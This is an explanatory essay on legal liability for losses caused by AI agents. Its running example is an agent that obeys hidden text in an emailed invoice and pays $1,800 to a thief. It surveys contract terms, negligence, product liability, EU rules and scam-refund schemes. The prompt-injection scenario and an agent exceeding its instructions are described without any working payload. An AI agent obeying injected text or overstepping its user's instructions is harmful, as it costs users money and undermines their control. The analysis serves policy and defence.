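| | OpenAI (ChatGPT, Dots) | Anthropic (Claude) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's actions | The user is "responsible for actions they take" | The user is responsible for "all Actions" | The user is "solely responsible" |
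| The most the company will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Set in a separate services agreement |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days, or small claims court | State or federal courts in San Francisco | Arbitration |
| Class actions | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

OpenAI's terms for Dots also require users to set limits for the agent, review what it does, watch their accounts and take payment errors to their bank. Microsoft also tells users to take payment disputes to their bank or card issuer, and Anthropic tells users not to rely on any action without independently confirming that it is accurate. Meanwhile, several banks were making customers responsible for payments their agents make, so the woman may have no contract that promises her a refund.

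If she pays $20 a month, OpenAI's cap is $240 and Anthropic's is $120, against a loss of $1,800. For a cap of $1,800, she would need a plan costing $150 a month from OpenAI or $300 from Anthropic. Google's cap is the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees, according to Loyal Agents Initiative's *Express disclaimer* (2026), a Stanford comparison of the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four companies accepted a duty of care or loyalty to the user, and paying for a better plan made no material difference.

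A user may owe the developer money. Users of Anthropic's and Microsoft's products promise to cover the developer's costs if somebody else brings a claim over their use. If hidden text led the woman's agent to forward the false invoice to a neighbour, and the neighbour sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask her to cover its costs. OpenAI asks for this promise only from businesses and organisations, which would include the two-person firm if it used a consumer plan.

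In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Small claims court is probably more practical for $1,800 because she would not need a lawyer, but the cap applies there too. The bar on class actions matters more when one flaw hurts many people. If the 100 victims in the earlier example, who lost $1,800 each, could sue together for $180,000, their claim might pay for a lawyer and a technical expert, which a single claim would not. OpenAI does provide for one arbitrator to hear similar claims in batches of up to 50 if at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days.

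Courts will not enforce every one of these clauses. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, a company generally cannot disclaim liability in advance for fraud or gross negligence, but it usually can for ordinary negligence. The Copilot terms call the product "for entertainment purposes only", but a Microsoft spokesperson described this as legacy language that the company would change, according to TechRound.

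Shops can also put duties on the user. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon addresses its conditions on agents to the customer who deploys one, not to the agent's maker.

### What businesses can negotiate

A large company buys through a signed order and can ask for different terms, such as a higher liability cap, prompt notice of security incidents or the right to audit the developer. Whether the developer agrees depends on how much the company spends.

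Standard business terms protect customers less than one might expect. OpenAI promises to cover its API and enterprise customers against claims that the agent's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but makes no similar promise about stolen money. In their business contracts, but not their consumer terms, OpenAI and xAI also expressly deny being the customer's legal agent. The security newsletter secureagentics describes a chief executive who wrongly assumed that his company could claim against the model's developer if an agent went rogue. Under standard terms, a large company would probably bear the $1,800 loss too.

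### Negligence and purely financial loss

Outside the contract, a user's most obvious claim is that the developer was negligent. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) list what American negligence law generally requires: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, proof that the breach caused the harm, a close enough connection between the breach and the harm, and damage.

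She could make a reasonable case on most of these. A careful developer could have removed invisible characters from emails or asked her to confirm a new account number, so doing neither looks like a breach. The attack was foreseeable, since developers publish their own test results for such attacks. Causation would be harder to prove, because the same model may follow a hidden instruction once and not the next time. But she would not need to explain the model's behaviour if she could show that a check on new payees would have stopped the payment whatever the model did.

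Her claim is most likely to fail on the question of duty. In the United States, Britain and many other places, people generally owe no duty to avoid causing others purely financial loss. If a builder carelessly cuts a power cable, a factory can claim for a machine that the power cut ruins, but usually not for lost sales. Courts worry that one mistake could otherwise lead to endless claims, and they expect people to divide financial risks by contract. The woman's loss is purely financial, since she suffered no injury or property damage.

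There are exceptions for people who take on responsibility for someone else's finances, such as accountants and some advisers. She could argue that a company selling an agent to pay bills has taken on a bookkeeper's responsibility. The developer would point to terms that put the responsibility on her. California's Supreme Court took a strict view in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), rejecting a homeowner's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change his loans. The court left financial losses that arise from a contract mainly to contract law, under which the cap would limit what the woman could recover.

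If the hidden text had instead made her agent turn off the heating in January and a pipe had burst, she could claim for the damaged floor, even though the developer would have been no more careless.

### Product liability

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. In a typical American claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused an injury or damaged other property. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled, and Nguyen and colleagues note that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

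Even if a court treated the agent as a defective product, the woman's loss would still be only financial. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that the country's Consumer Protection Act explicitly excludes economic loss from the harm for which a product's maker must pay. The Act also excludes free services, so a claim for money lost through a free agent would fail on two grounds.

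Kumar and colleagues also expect causation to be difficult to prove, since AI failures often come from design choices rather than a distinct fault. Courts can still judge a design, though, and Kumar and colleagues cite a California jury that found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for social media features that had harmed a young woman's mental health. But her harm was a personal injury, so her claim did not face the same obstacle as a claim over the heating invoice.

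### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding this, so a security flaw can be a defect.

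Several of the directive's rules would help someone whose agent a criminal had deceived:

- The developer cannot reduce its liability because a criminal also contributed to the damage, though the victim's own carelessness may reduce it.
- Terms of service cannot exclude or limit the liability.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
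- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.
- The company remains liable for a defect that appears after the sale because it failed to supply a necessary security update.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, they can be held jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. Developers who supply free open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt. A hobbyist who installs an agent supplied this way may therefore have no one to sue, unless a company has built the software into a product it sells.

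The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss. The table applies these rules to a defective agent that obeys hidden text:

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Pays $1,800 to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Turns off the heating, so that a pipe bursts at home | Yes, for the damaged property |
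| Deletes family photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money or they are gone for good |
| Deletes the two-person firm's customer records | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Publishes private letters | No, unless the victim suffers a medically recognised psychological injury |

The directive thus removes most of the obstacles that a victim of prompt injection would face, but it does not cover the loss most likely to follow when an agent can access a bank account. A substantial modification can bring an agent that was on sale before the cut-off date under the new rules, but agents change every few weeks, and courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

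### A duty to ship secure settings

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products before anything goes wrong. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including the remote services they need to work. A browser extension or phone app that runs an agent would normally fall within it, but an agent available only through a website might not.

Manufacturers must supply these products with secure default settings. They must also assess cybersecurity risks, protect against unauthorised access and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, including the one on default settings, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5%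 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not specify which settings make an AI agent secure by default. A regulator could decide that an agent that pays unfamiliar accounts without asking fails this requirement, but the developer could reply that its automated check is safer than a confirmation request that people ignore. Manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Read strictly, this rule would be hard for agents to meet, because developers know about prompt injection and have not eliminated it. Regulators may instead accept an agent if limits on what it can do keep a successful attack from causing much damage.

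The woman with the heating invoice would not receive compensation under the Act. But if a company breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of damage a victim suffered, the court presumes a defect, which makes a product liability claim easier. This presumption would help the owner of the burst pipe more than it would help her.

### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law is more promising because it treats lost money as a harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An agent that pays new accounts in response to invisible text arguably meets the first two conditions, but the developer would dispute the third. Only the commission can enforce this law, and it may never take up her case.

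To sue for herself, she would have to use state law. Under California's general unfair competition law, she could recover money the company took from her, such as subscription fees, but not the $1,800 that went to a thief. Another California statute allows damages for certain deceptive practices, but she would have to show that the company misled her and that she lost money because of it.

The user in the invoice example would lose on that point if the developer was honest about the risk. Anthropic warns in its terms that actions may not "operate as you intended" and advises users not to use its browser extension for banking. She would have a better case against a company that told retired people in its advertisements to hand over their bills and stop worrying, but told them in its terms to check everything.

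A British customer who pays for her agent has a stronger claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide a service with reasonable care and skill. It cannot exclude this duty in its terms, and any clause that caps compensation must be fair. Because the duty is part of the contract, she can claim for purely financial loss. She would still have to prove that a reasonably careful developer would have checked the new account, and that the check would have prevented her loss. No British court has yet applied the duty to an invoice like hers, so developers do not know how much care it requires.

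EU law also requires digital services to have the security that consumers can reasonably expect, even when consumers provide personal data instead of money. It entitles them to have a faulty service fixed or to get their money back, but leaves compensation for a stolen $1,800 to each country's law.

### What agency law can and cannot supply

If the woman had hired a person to pay her bills, that person would legally be her agent. An agent owes duties of loyalty and care to the person they act for, who is called the principal. The agent must also stay within their authority and tell the principal things she would want to know. A principal can sue for financial loss when a careless agent breaches these duties, so agency law would avoid the obstacle that defeats the woman's negligence claim.

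Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and economic theory to identify the problems that AI agents raise. One is that an agent knows more than its principal. The woman's agent had read the text that changed the account number, but she had not. Another is that the agent has to use discretion, because the instruction "pay my bills" does not settle whether it may pay an account it has never paid before. In a larger example from Kolt, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform without specifying which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

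Agency law answers such questions for people, but its answers are difficult to apply to software. The legal relationship arises only if the principal agrees that the agent will act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. Software cannot legally agree to anything. The company behind it can, but developers do not accept this role in their consumer terms. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, the report behind the Stanford comparison, Greenwood (2026) treats this as a practical obstacle that comes before any debate about duties.

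A court could still look past the contract, since what the parties do can matter more than what they call it. The woman would argue that a company that reads her mail and spends her money on her instructions is acting as her agent, whatever its terms say. But a ruling in her favour might hurt her in a dispute with her bank. A principal is usually bound by what her agent does within its authority, so the bank could argue that she had authorised the payment.

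Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents would work. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, check their work and sue them for dishonesty, but software has no wages to lose, makes decisions that people may be unable to interpret, and can act faster than anyone can watch. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable. For the heating invoice, this could be as modest as a record the bank could check to see where the account number came from.

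Another part of agency law makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Nguyen and colleagues explain that if courts treated an AI system like its deployer's employee, the deployer would take on the system's whole share of the fault. This would stop a company from escaping liability by blaming its software, but the victim could still recover only for the kinds of loss that the law compensates.

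Some people want legislators to create the missing duties. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* argues that the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent should both owe the user a duty of loyalty, especially where the stakes are high. According to Forkast, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026, the AI AGENT Act, with duties that users could not sign away. A duty of loyalty would cover an agent that secretly favours shops that pay its developer. It would do little in the invoice case, where the agent was deceived rather than disloyal. Warner's draft also includes a duty of care, which would fit that case much better.

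### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer whose agent paid a thief therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody at the company decided to make the payment.

Under AB 316, the woman must still prove every part of her claim, including that the law recognises her kind of loss, and the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were at fault. AB 316 also applies to users. If the woman's agent had sent the false invoice to a neighbour, she could not defend herself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

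Ruling out the AI as a culprit does not ensure that its maker gets the blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

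Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They blamed it more often for the manuscript and the deleted data, where the deployer was described as having a part in causing the harm.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI (73%), part of its share moved to the victim, the user or both, and not to the deployer. Only the victim's share rose in 23, only the user's in 31, and both in 17. Some of this shift was arithmetic, since a juror who scales up everyone's share in proportion also gives more to the victim. With that effect removed, blame still moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

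One juror in the manuscript case first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was no longer in the case, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. The deployer's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be divided among the other three.

In the study, the victim and the user are different people, but the woman with the invoice is both. If a jury divided the fault in her case as that juror did, she would bear 70% of it and, in a state that simply deducts her share, recover $540 of her $1,800. If the deployer absorbed the AI's 15% instead, she would recover $990. Many states give nothing to a victim who bears more than half of the fault, so there the juror's division would leave her with nothing instead of $990.

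Real jurors might behave differently. They hear from lawyers and witnesses and have to agree on a verdict, while these participants read a paragraph and decided alone. If the case involved a thief, jurors would also put some of the blame on the thief. Many disputes about agents will never reach a jury, because the users have agreed to arbitration.

The researchers also told participants how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect payments, to see whether they would adjust them to get a particular result. Few did. Under rules where a small change in fault can cross a threshold that decides who pays, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect everything from the deployer if the user had no money.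 They acknowledge that this would not help when blame shifts to the victim, so it would do little for the woman.

### The developers' case

Developers can fairly say that users decide what an agent does and what it can reach. They don't know whether a customer will connect an account with $200 in it or her life savings. The secureagentics newsletter compares this position to that of a hammer manufacturer, who owes nothing to a customer who hits his own thumb, but objects that a hammer doesn't read outside data and mistake it for instructions. A woman whose agent makes that mistake while paying her heating bill didn't choose the account that received her money. The developers' argument is stronger when a user overrides a clear warning and lets an agent pay anyone.

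The thief is the wrongdoer, as developers can also point out, but the law sometimes holds a second party responsible for failing to guard against a crime it could foresee, such as a landlord who leaves the front door without a working lock after several break-ins. The difficulty is deciding how much protection to require. If developers had to pay for every successful attack, however careful they had been, they would be insuring customers against crime. A duty to take specific precautions, such as confirming new payees, would be fairer and easier to follow.

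Their most serious objection is that liability could end cheap agents. One flaw can affect every customer at once, so a developer with 100,000 customers who each lost $1,800 would owe $180 million. A large company might survive that, but a start-up would not, and the developer of a free agent has no subscription income to pay with. Nguyen and colleagues accept that liability might slow down smaller developers, but think that stronger incentives to prevent harm would justify this. Legislators could also limit the total liability or require insurance, provided the limit for each customer was high enough to cover an ordinary loss, which $120 is not.

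A general warning would not have helped the woman with the invoice, who could not see the hidden text. Developers may still argue that they warn users clearly and that adults can decide which risks to take. According to secureagentics, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, acknowledged in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that making end users responsible for governing their agents will probably not work in every case. It suggested that suppliers might eventually have to build in robust controls before anyone deploys an agent. The regulator was concerned with personal data and did not announce a new rule.

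## Liability: placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Payment law, contract law and negligence law give the woman with the heating invoice different answers, and nobody wrote them with AI agents in mind. Legislators writing a new rule could start from the argument in legal economics that a loss should fall on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the book the most important work on the theory of accident law in half a century.

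### Calabresi's argument

Applied to agents, the argument has five premises:

1. A good liability rule keeps the combined cost of losses and precautions as low as possible.
2. A party takes a precaution if it costs less than the losses the party would otherwise pay for.
3. For each kind of loss, one party (the least-cost avoider) can prevent it more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Legislators or judges can identify that party.
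5. That party knows in advance that it will have to pay, and cannot escape paying.

If all five hold, making the least-cost avoider pay leads it to take every precaution worth taking, and nobody wastes money on the rest.

The thief could have prevented the loss at no cost by not stealing, but doesn't satisfy the fifth premise, because victims rarely find the thief and almost never collect. So the choice is among the parties a court can reach: the woman, her bank, the thief's bank and the developer. Leaving the loss with the woman wouldn't punish the thief, and she is just as honest as the companies, so making her pay may seem as unfair as making one of them pay.

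Calabresi also wanted the law to spread losses. Losing $1,800 hurts one pensioner far more than paying $3.60 hurts each of 500 customers. This is a reason to compensate her even if doing so prevents no future losses. A liability rule therefore has to both prevent losses and spread them, and it can do one well and the other badly.

### The heating invoice in numbers

In the earlier invented example, the woman's expected loss from this theft is $3.60 a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her bank can spend $0.50 per customer a year on checking new payees, which stops half of such thefts, and that the agent's developer can spend $0.30 on an approval step for new payees, which stops 70%.

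The bank's check saves $1.80 and the developer's step saves $2.52, so each is worth its cost and the developer is the least-cost avoider. If the two measures catch thefts independently, together they stop 85% of them. The table shows what each company would do if it cared only about its own costs. All amounts are per customer per year.

| Who pays for a theft | Bank's check | Developer's step | Cost of precautions | Remaining thefts | Total |
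|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | No | No | $0 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| The bank | Yes | No | $0.50 | $1.80 | $2.30 |
| The developer | No | Yes | $0.30 | $1.08 | $1.38 |
| Bank and developer, half each | No | Yes | $0.30 | $1.08 | $1.38 |
| Whichever company skipped its precaution | Yes | Yes | $0.80 | $0.54 | $1.34 |

When the two companies split the loss equally, the bank drops its check. Once the developer has added its step, thefts cost $1.08, and the bank pays half of that. The bank's check costs 50 cents and would halve the loss, saving 54 cents, but the bank and the developer would each get 27 cents of that saving.

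The last row improves on developer liability by only four cents. If the bank's check mostly caught thefts that the developer's step had already stopped, the 50 cents would be wasted. A legislator would need good data to know whether the two overlap that much, which is a weakness in the fourth premise.

The top row is too pessimistic, since developers already spend money on security to protect their reputations. The woman could also pay 30 cents more for an agent with the approval step, but only if she knew about the risk and could compare agents, and she can hardly compare them using the published test results.

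The developer's 30 cents also leaves out the customer's time. Calling a firm to confirm a new account number takes five minutes, which the earlier example valued at $1.25. The step saves $2.52 a year, so it is worth taking if she makes one such call a year, for a total cost of $1.55, but not if she makes two, for $2.80. A developer that pays for thefts but not for its customers' time may therefore ask too many questions. A bank could spare her some of the calls by silently comparing names and account numbers.

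Sometimes neither precaution works without the other. The bank may need the developer to label payments that come from an agent, and the developer may need the bank to say who owns an account. Suppose the two precautions together stop 90% of thefts for $0.80, and either alone stops none. If only the bank is liable, it must either pay the developer to cooperate or refuse agents altogether. If they split the loss, each saves $1.62 when both act, but neither will act first unless it trusts the other to follow. A rule that gives each company its own duty removes that problem.

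*Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, shows that two parties may both take too little care when either could have prevented the loss and a court decides afterwards which could have done so more cheaply. Neither knows the other's costs, so neither can predict who will lose in court, and any care one takes also protects the other from liability. A bank and a developer that know little about each other's systems are in roughly this position. Announcing each party's duties in advance would help here too.

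### Cash machines and customers' devices

Banks and their customers had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when customers' statements began to list cash withdrawals they had not made, although the bank's computer showed that someone had used their card and PIN. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson compared how two countries handled these "phantom withdrawals".

In the United States, a court believed a customer over her bank's experts. According to Anderson, the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or must have been robbed by a friend or relative.

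The American rule helped promote cameras at cash machines and better cryptography. Some customers abused it, but false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. In Britain, banks habitually blamed customers, which hid the fraud. Thefts by bank staff usually showed up as withdrawals near the victim's home, and the banks took this as evidence that the cardholder had been careless.

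In June 1992, a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine withdrawals made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit by customers, the official estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, which would mean that about a quarter of people who used a cash machine weekly for 50 years would have a problem.

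Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Anderson found it inside the banks, although critics of refunds usually expect it from customers. Staff could steal with little fear of being caught because the bank would blame the customer. The banks also had no central record of complaints, so they could not monitor patterns of fraud properly.

Anderson was not neutral. He was an expert witness for the customers, 2,000 of whom sued 13 banks for £2 million, according to his later slides, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). The two countries also differed in ways other than their refund rules. Liability did not make American banks buy every available protection. At least 1,000 of them processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed the secure hardware Visa recommended for protecting PINs.

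British banks also controlled the evidence. *Security Protocols and Evidence* quotes a 2002 submission in which Barclays said that its contract made its own records "conclusive evidence" except for obvious errors. An agent's owner faces two companies that control evidence. The bank's records show that her agent made the payment, and the developer's log shows why. If she has to prove her case without that log, she is in about as weak a position as the cash-machine customers were.

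When criminals began targeting customers' own computers, banks extended their defences to those computers. After American regulators asked for stronger logins in 2005, some banks displayed a picture that the customer had chosen, to prove that the website was genuine. Within a year, researchers had shown how a fake site could relay the picture, and studies found that customers didn't notice when it was missing. Malicious software then began to operate within sessions after customers had logged in. Businesses sued, and banks whose security wasn't commercially reasonable had to bear the losses. Banks began to recognise customers' devices and confirm transfers through a separate channel. Later they hardened their phone apps and measured how customers typed.

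Regulators ordered some of these controls directly, so we can't isolate the effect of liability from this history. Banks can also spend money on a precaution that barely works, as they did with the pictures. But the later controls moved the check away from any device that a criminal might control. Some German banks, for example, had customers approve payments on a separate gadget that displayed the payee and the amount. An agent also sits between the customer and the bank, and a criminal might control it too, so a similar check would have to run outside the agent.

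### Britain: refunds shared by two banks

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund victims of authorised payment scams. The main rules are these:

- The victim's bank normally refunds the money within five business days, and the bank that received it pays half of the refund.
- The compulsory refund stops at £85,000. The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.
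- The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- It may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring warnings or failing to report the scam promptly.
- It may not refuse or deduct anything on these grounds if the customer's vulnerability had a material effect on their ability to protect themselves.

The two-person firm could claim too, if deceiving its agent counts as deceiving the customer.

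The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to study the first year. The consultancy collected data from 23 payment firms and estimated that the value of these scams was 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the most exposed firms improved most. Before the rule, banks that received stolen money generally refunded none of it. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period often move back towards the average anyway, which could explain some of the difference. But one firm said it invested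 in new fraud models and in software that holds risky payments mainly because it might have to pay refunds.

Some criminals moved to scams that send money abroad, which the rule does not cover. Reported losses to these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the policy's net benefit at between £17 million and £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and scams that victims have not yet reported fell as much as the others, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The consultancy still believes the benefit is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. On these figures, the scheme prevents fraud, but its net benefit is modest at best.

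The evidence that victims get more money back is stronger. Banks refunded 65% of the money lost to these scams, up from 54%, a rise worth £39 million a year to customers. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports a higher figure, 88%, for the 18 months to March 2026, because it leaves out claims that banks rule ineligible. Refunds still vary widely between banks, from 21% of losses at one firm to 94% at another, though differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap.

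Banks had warned that refunds would make customers careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, and banks have rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer took too little care. This is weak reassurance, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers was hard to use, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed, so it could not have made the rest careless.

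For agents, the more important question is which precautions a refund would make people drop. By Herley's reasoning, the woman shouldn't spend $130 worth of time a year guarding against a $3.60 loss, so a refund does no harm if it persuades her to stop. It would do harm if it led her to give up easy precautions, such as a payment alert or a limit on what the agent may spend. An excess of $100 would cost her only 20 cents a year on average, which is too little to make her inspect every payment but perhaps enough to make her think before removing the limit. With that excess, however, someone who lost $90 would get nothing back.

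Another objection is that banks pass the cost on to everyone. In Britain, total refunds stayed the same because the fall in fraud offset the more generous refunds. But firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, or about £1 per adult. The cost varies between firms, and at one firm the increase in refunds alone equalled 2.6% of revenue.

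Customers who never use an agent could reasonably object to paying for those who do. In the invented example, bank liability costs $2.30 a year for each customer with an agent. If one customer in ten has an agent and the bank spreads the cost over all its customers, each pays 23 cents a year. If the developer is liable instead, only its users pay, and the cost of $1.38 a year each would add less than 1% to a $20 monthly subscription.

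A bank could also avoid refunds by turning away the people most likely to need them. Suppose a customer has a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $1,800, and the bank earns $30 a year on the $1,000 she keeps in her account. Her expected refund is $180 a year, so the bank would do better to close her account. British protection for vulnerable customers strengthens this incentive, because the bank can neither deduct the excess from their refunds nor refuse to refund them for being careless. Frontier Economics reports worries that banks will turn such customers away, but no clear evidence so far that they do. A regulator could require banks to keep these customers and allow the banks to offer them an account that pays only confirmed payees.

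Banks' main objection is that they can't see what the customer told her agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists discussed this problem at a bankers' conference in November, where a New York enforcement lawyer said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

The objection holds when the agent misreads an order. If the woman says $180 and the agent sends the heating firm $1,800, the bank sees an ordinary payment to a familiar account. The objection is weaker when the money goes to a thief. British banks don't know what a scammer tells a customer on the phone either, but they can see an unfamiliar payee or a recently opened account that collects money from strangers. The rule made receiving banks look for such accounts, which they could do without knowing the customer's instructions.

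### Singapore and Australia: payment for breached duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began on 16 December 2024, makes companies pay for phishing scam losses only if they fail to take specified precautions. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) describes the order of payment as a "waterfall", in which the bank bears the whole loss if it breached a duty. If it did not, a telecom company that breached one of its duties pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the full loss, as Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) explained when the government proposed the scheme.

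The duties are specific enough to check. According to MariBank, a Singaporean digital bank, a bank must block high-risk activities for at least 12 hours after a login on a new device, and must send alerts in real time. It must also watch for a large balance being drained rapidly, and block or hold those transfers for at least 24 hours. Telecom companies must help keep fraudulent texts from reaching customers.

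Duties like these can prevent fraud without changing who pays. In January 2023, almost two years before the framework began, Singapore required organisations to register any name they send texts under. Scam text cases fell by 70% within three months, according to IMDA (2023), the country's telecom regulator. This is a before-and-after count from the agency that introduced the register, and scammers can switch to other channels, but such a large, quick fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

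The framework provides much weaker compensation than the British scheme because it leaves out most victims. MAS, Singapore's central bank, reports in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that victims made the transfers themselves in 79% of the country's scam cases in the first half of 2025. A year later, the share was above 80%, as Chris Banks (2026) notes in *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*. The framework does not cover these transfers. It also excludes cards and business accounts, so the two-person firm would get nothing.

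Victims outside the framework have to bargain. *Fraud, scam claims against S'pore financial firms rise for third year* (Chor, 2026) describes a 74-year-old woman who sent about S$1.2 million to scammers posing as bank and government officials. They had told her to keep their supposed investigation secret, so when the bank asked about the transfers, she said she was buying a property. At mediation, the bank denied liability and offered her 10% as goodwill, which she accepted. In Britain, she could probably have claimed a refund of up to £85,000 for a domestic transfer. That claim would fail if the bank showed she had been grossly negligent, unless she counted as vulnerable.

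Singapore's mediation centre received 1,515 fraud and scam claims in the year to June 2026, 18% more than the year before. Of the customers whose cases it completed, 63% accepted a settlement and 27% dropped the matter after mediation. These figures show that many people still had to argue for their money after the framework began, but not how much anyone recovered.

A tribunal's decision about a credit card shows how the carelessness test could be unfair to people who use agents. *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* (Toh, 2026) describes a man who lost his claim for S$3,456. The tribunal held that giving card details or a login code to a scammer was not gross negligence, but that ignoring repeated warnings was. An agent that sorts its owner's email may file such warnings away before she sees them. A fair rule would depend on whether the warning reached her, not only on whether the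 bank sent it.

Holding suspicious payments also delays legitimate ones. MAS says that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate, and that the 24-hour holds have already inconvenienced customers. In September 2026, Singapore's parliament gave police new powers to disable accounts linked to scams, and members worried about innocent people, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). Someone whose account is frozen may be unable to pay the rent. A company that pays only for missed thefts has a reason to block too much, so it should also be responsible for wrongful blocks.

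Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, extends duties to more of the companies that a scam passes through. Its first targets are banks, telecom companies and digital platforms, including social media and paid search advertising. Once the government brings a sector under the framework, its companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Fines can reach around A$50 million. Customers don't get automatic refunds, but they can complain to an ombudsman and win compensation from companies that failed in their duties. The ombudsman can divide the loss among several companies.

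Including platforms answers a complaint that Frontier Economics often heard in Britain. About 69% of British payment scams, by number, begin on online platforms, but only the banks pay. A platform that removes one fake advertisement may protect thousands of people, while each bank sees only its own customers' payments.

The Australian framework is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents more fraud than refunds do. "Reasonable steps" is vaguer than a 12-hour block, so victims and companies may argue about it for longer. The framework does not initially cover developers of agents, although the government can add sectors. Until it does, an Australian whose agent paid a thief could use the framework to complain about the bank but not about the company that built the agent.

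### Voluntary guarantees and insurance

Some companies may accept the loss without a law. In April 2026, American Express announced a guarantee for purchases by AI agents. Its own statement, American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, promises that "in the future" the company will protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The outline terms set several conditions:

- The customer must have an eligible American credit card.
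- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send a record of what the customer asked for, which she has confirmed.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- She must first try to return it, where possible.

If the claim succeeds, American Express covers the full charge and other reasonable costs. It may reject claims about matters of taste, such as a request for the "best" hotel, and it can change the terms at any time.

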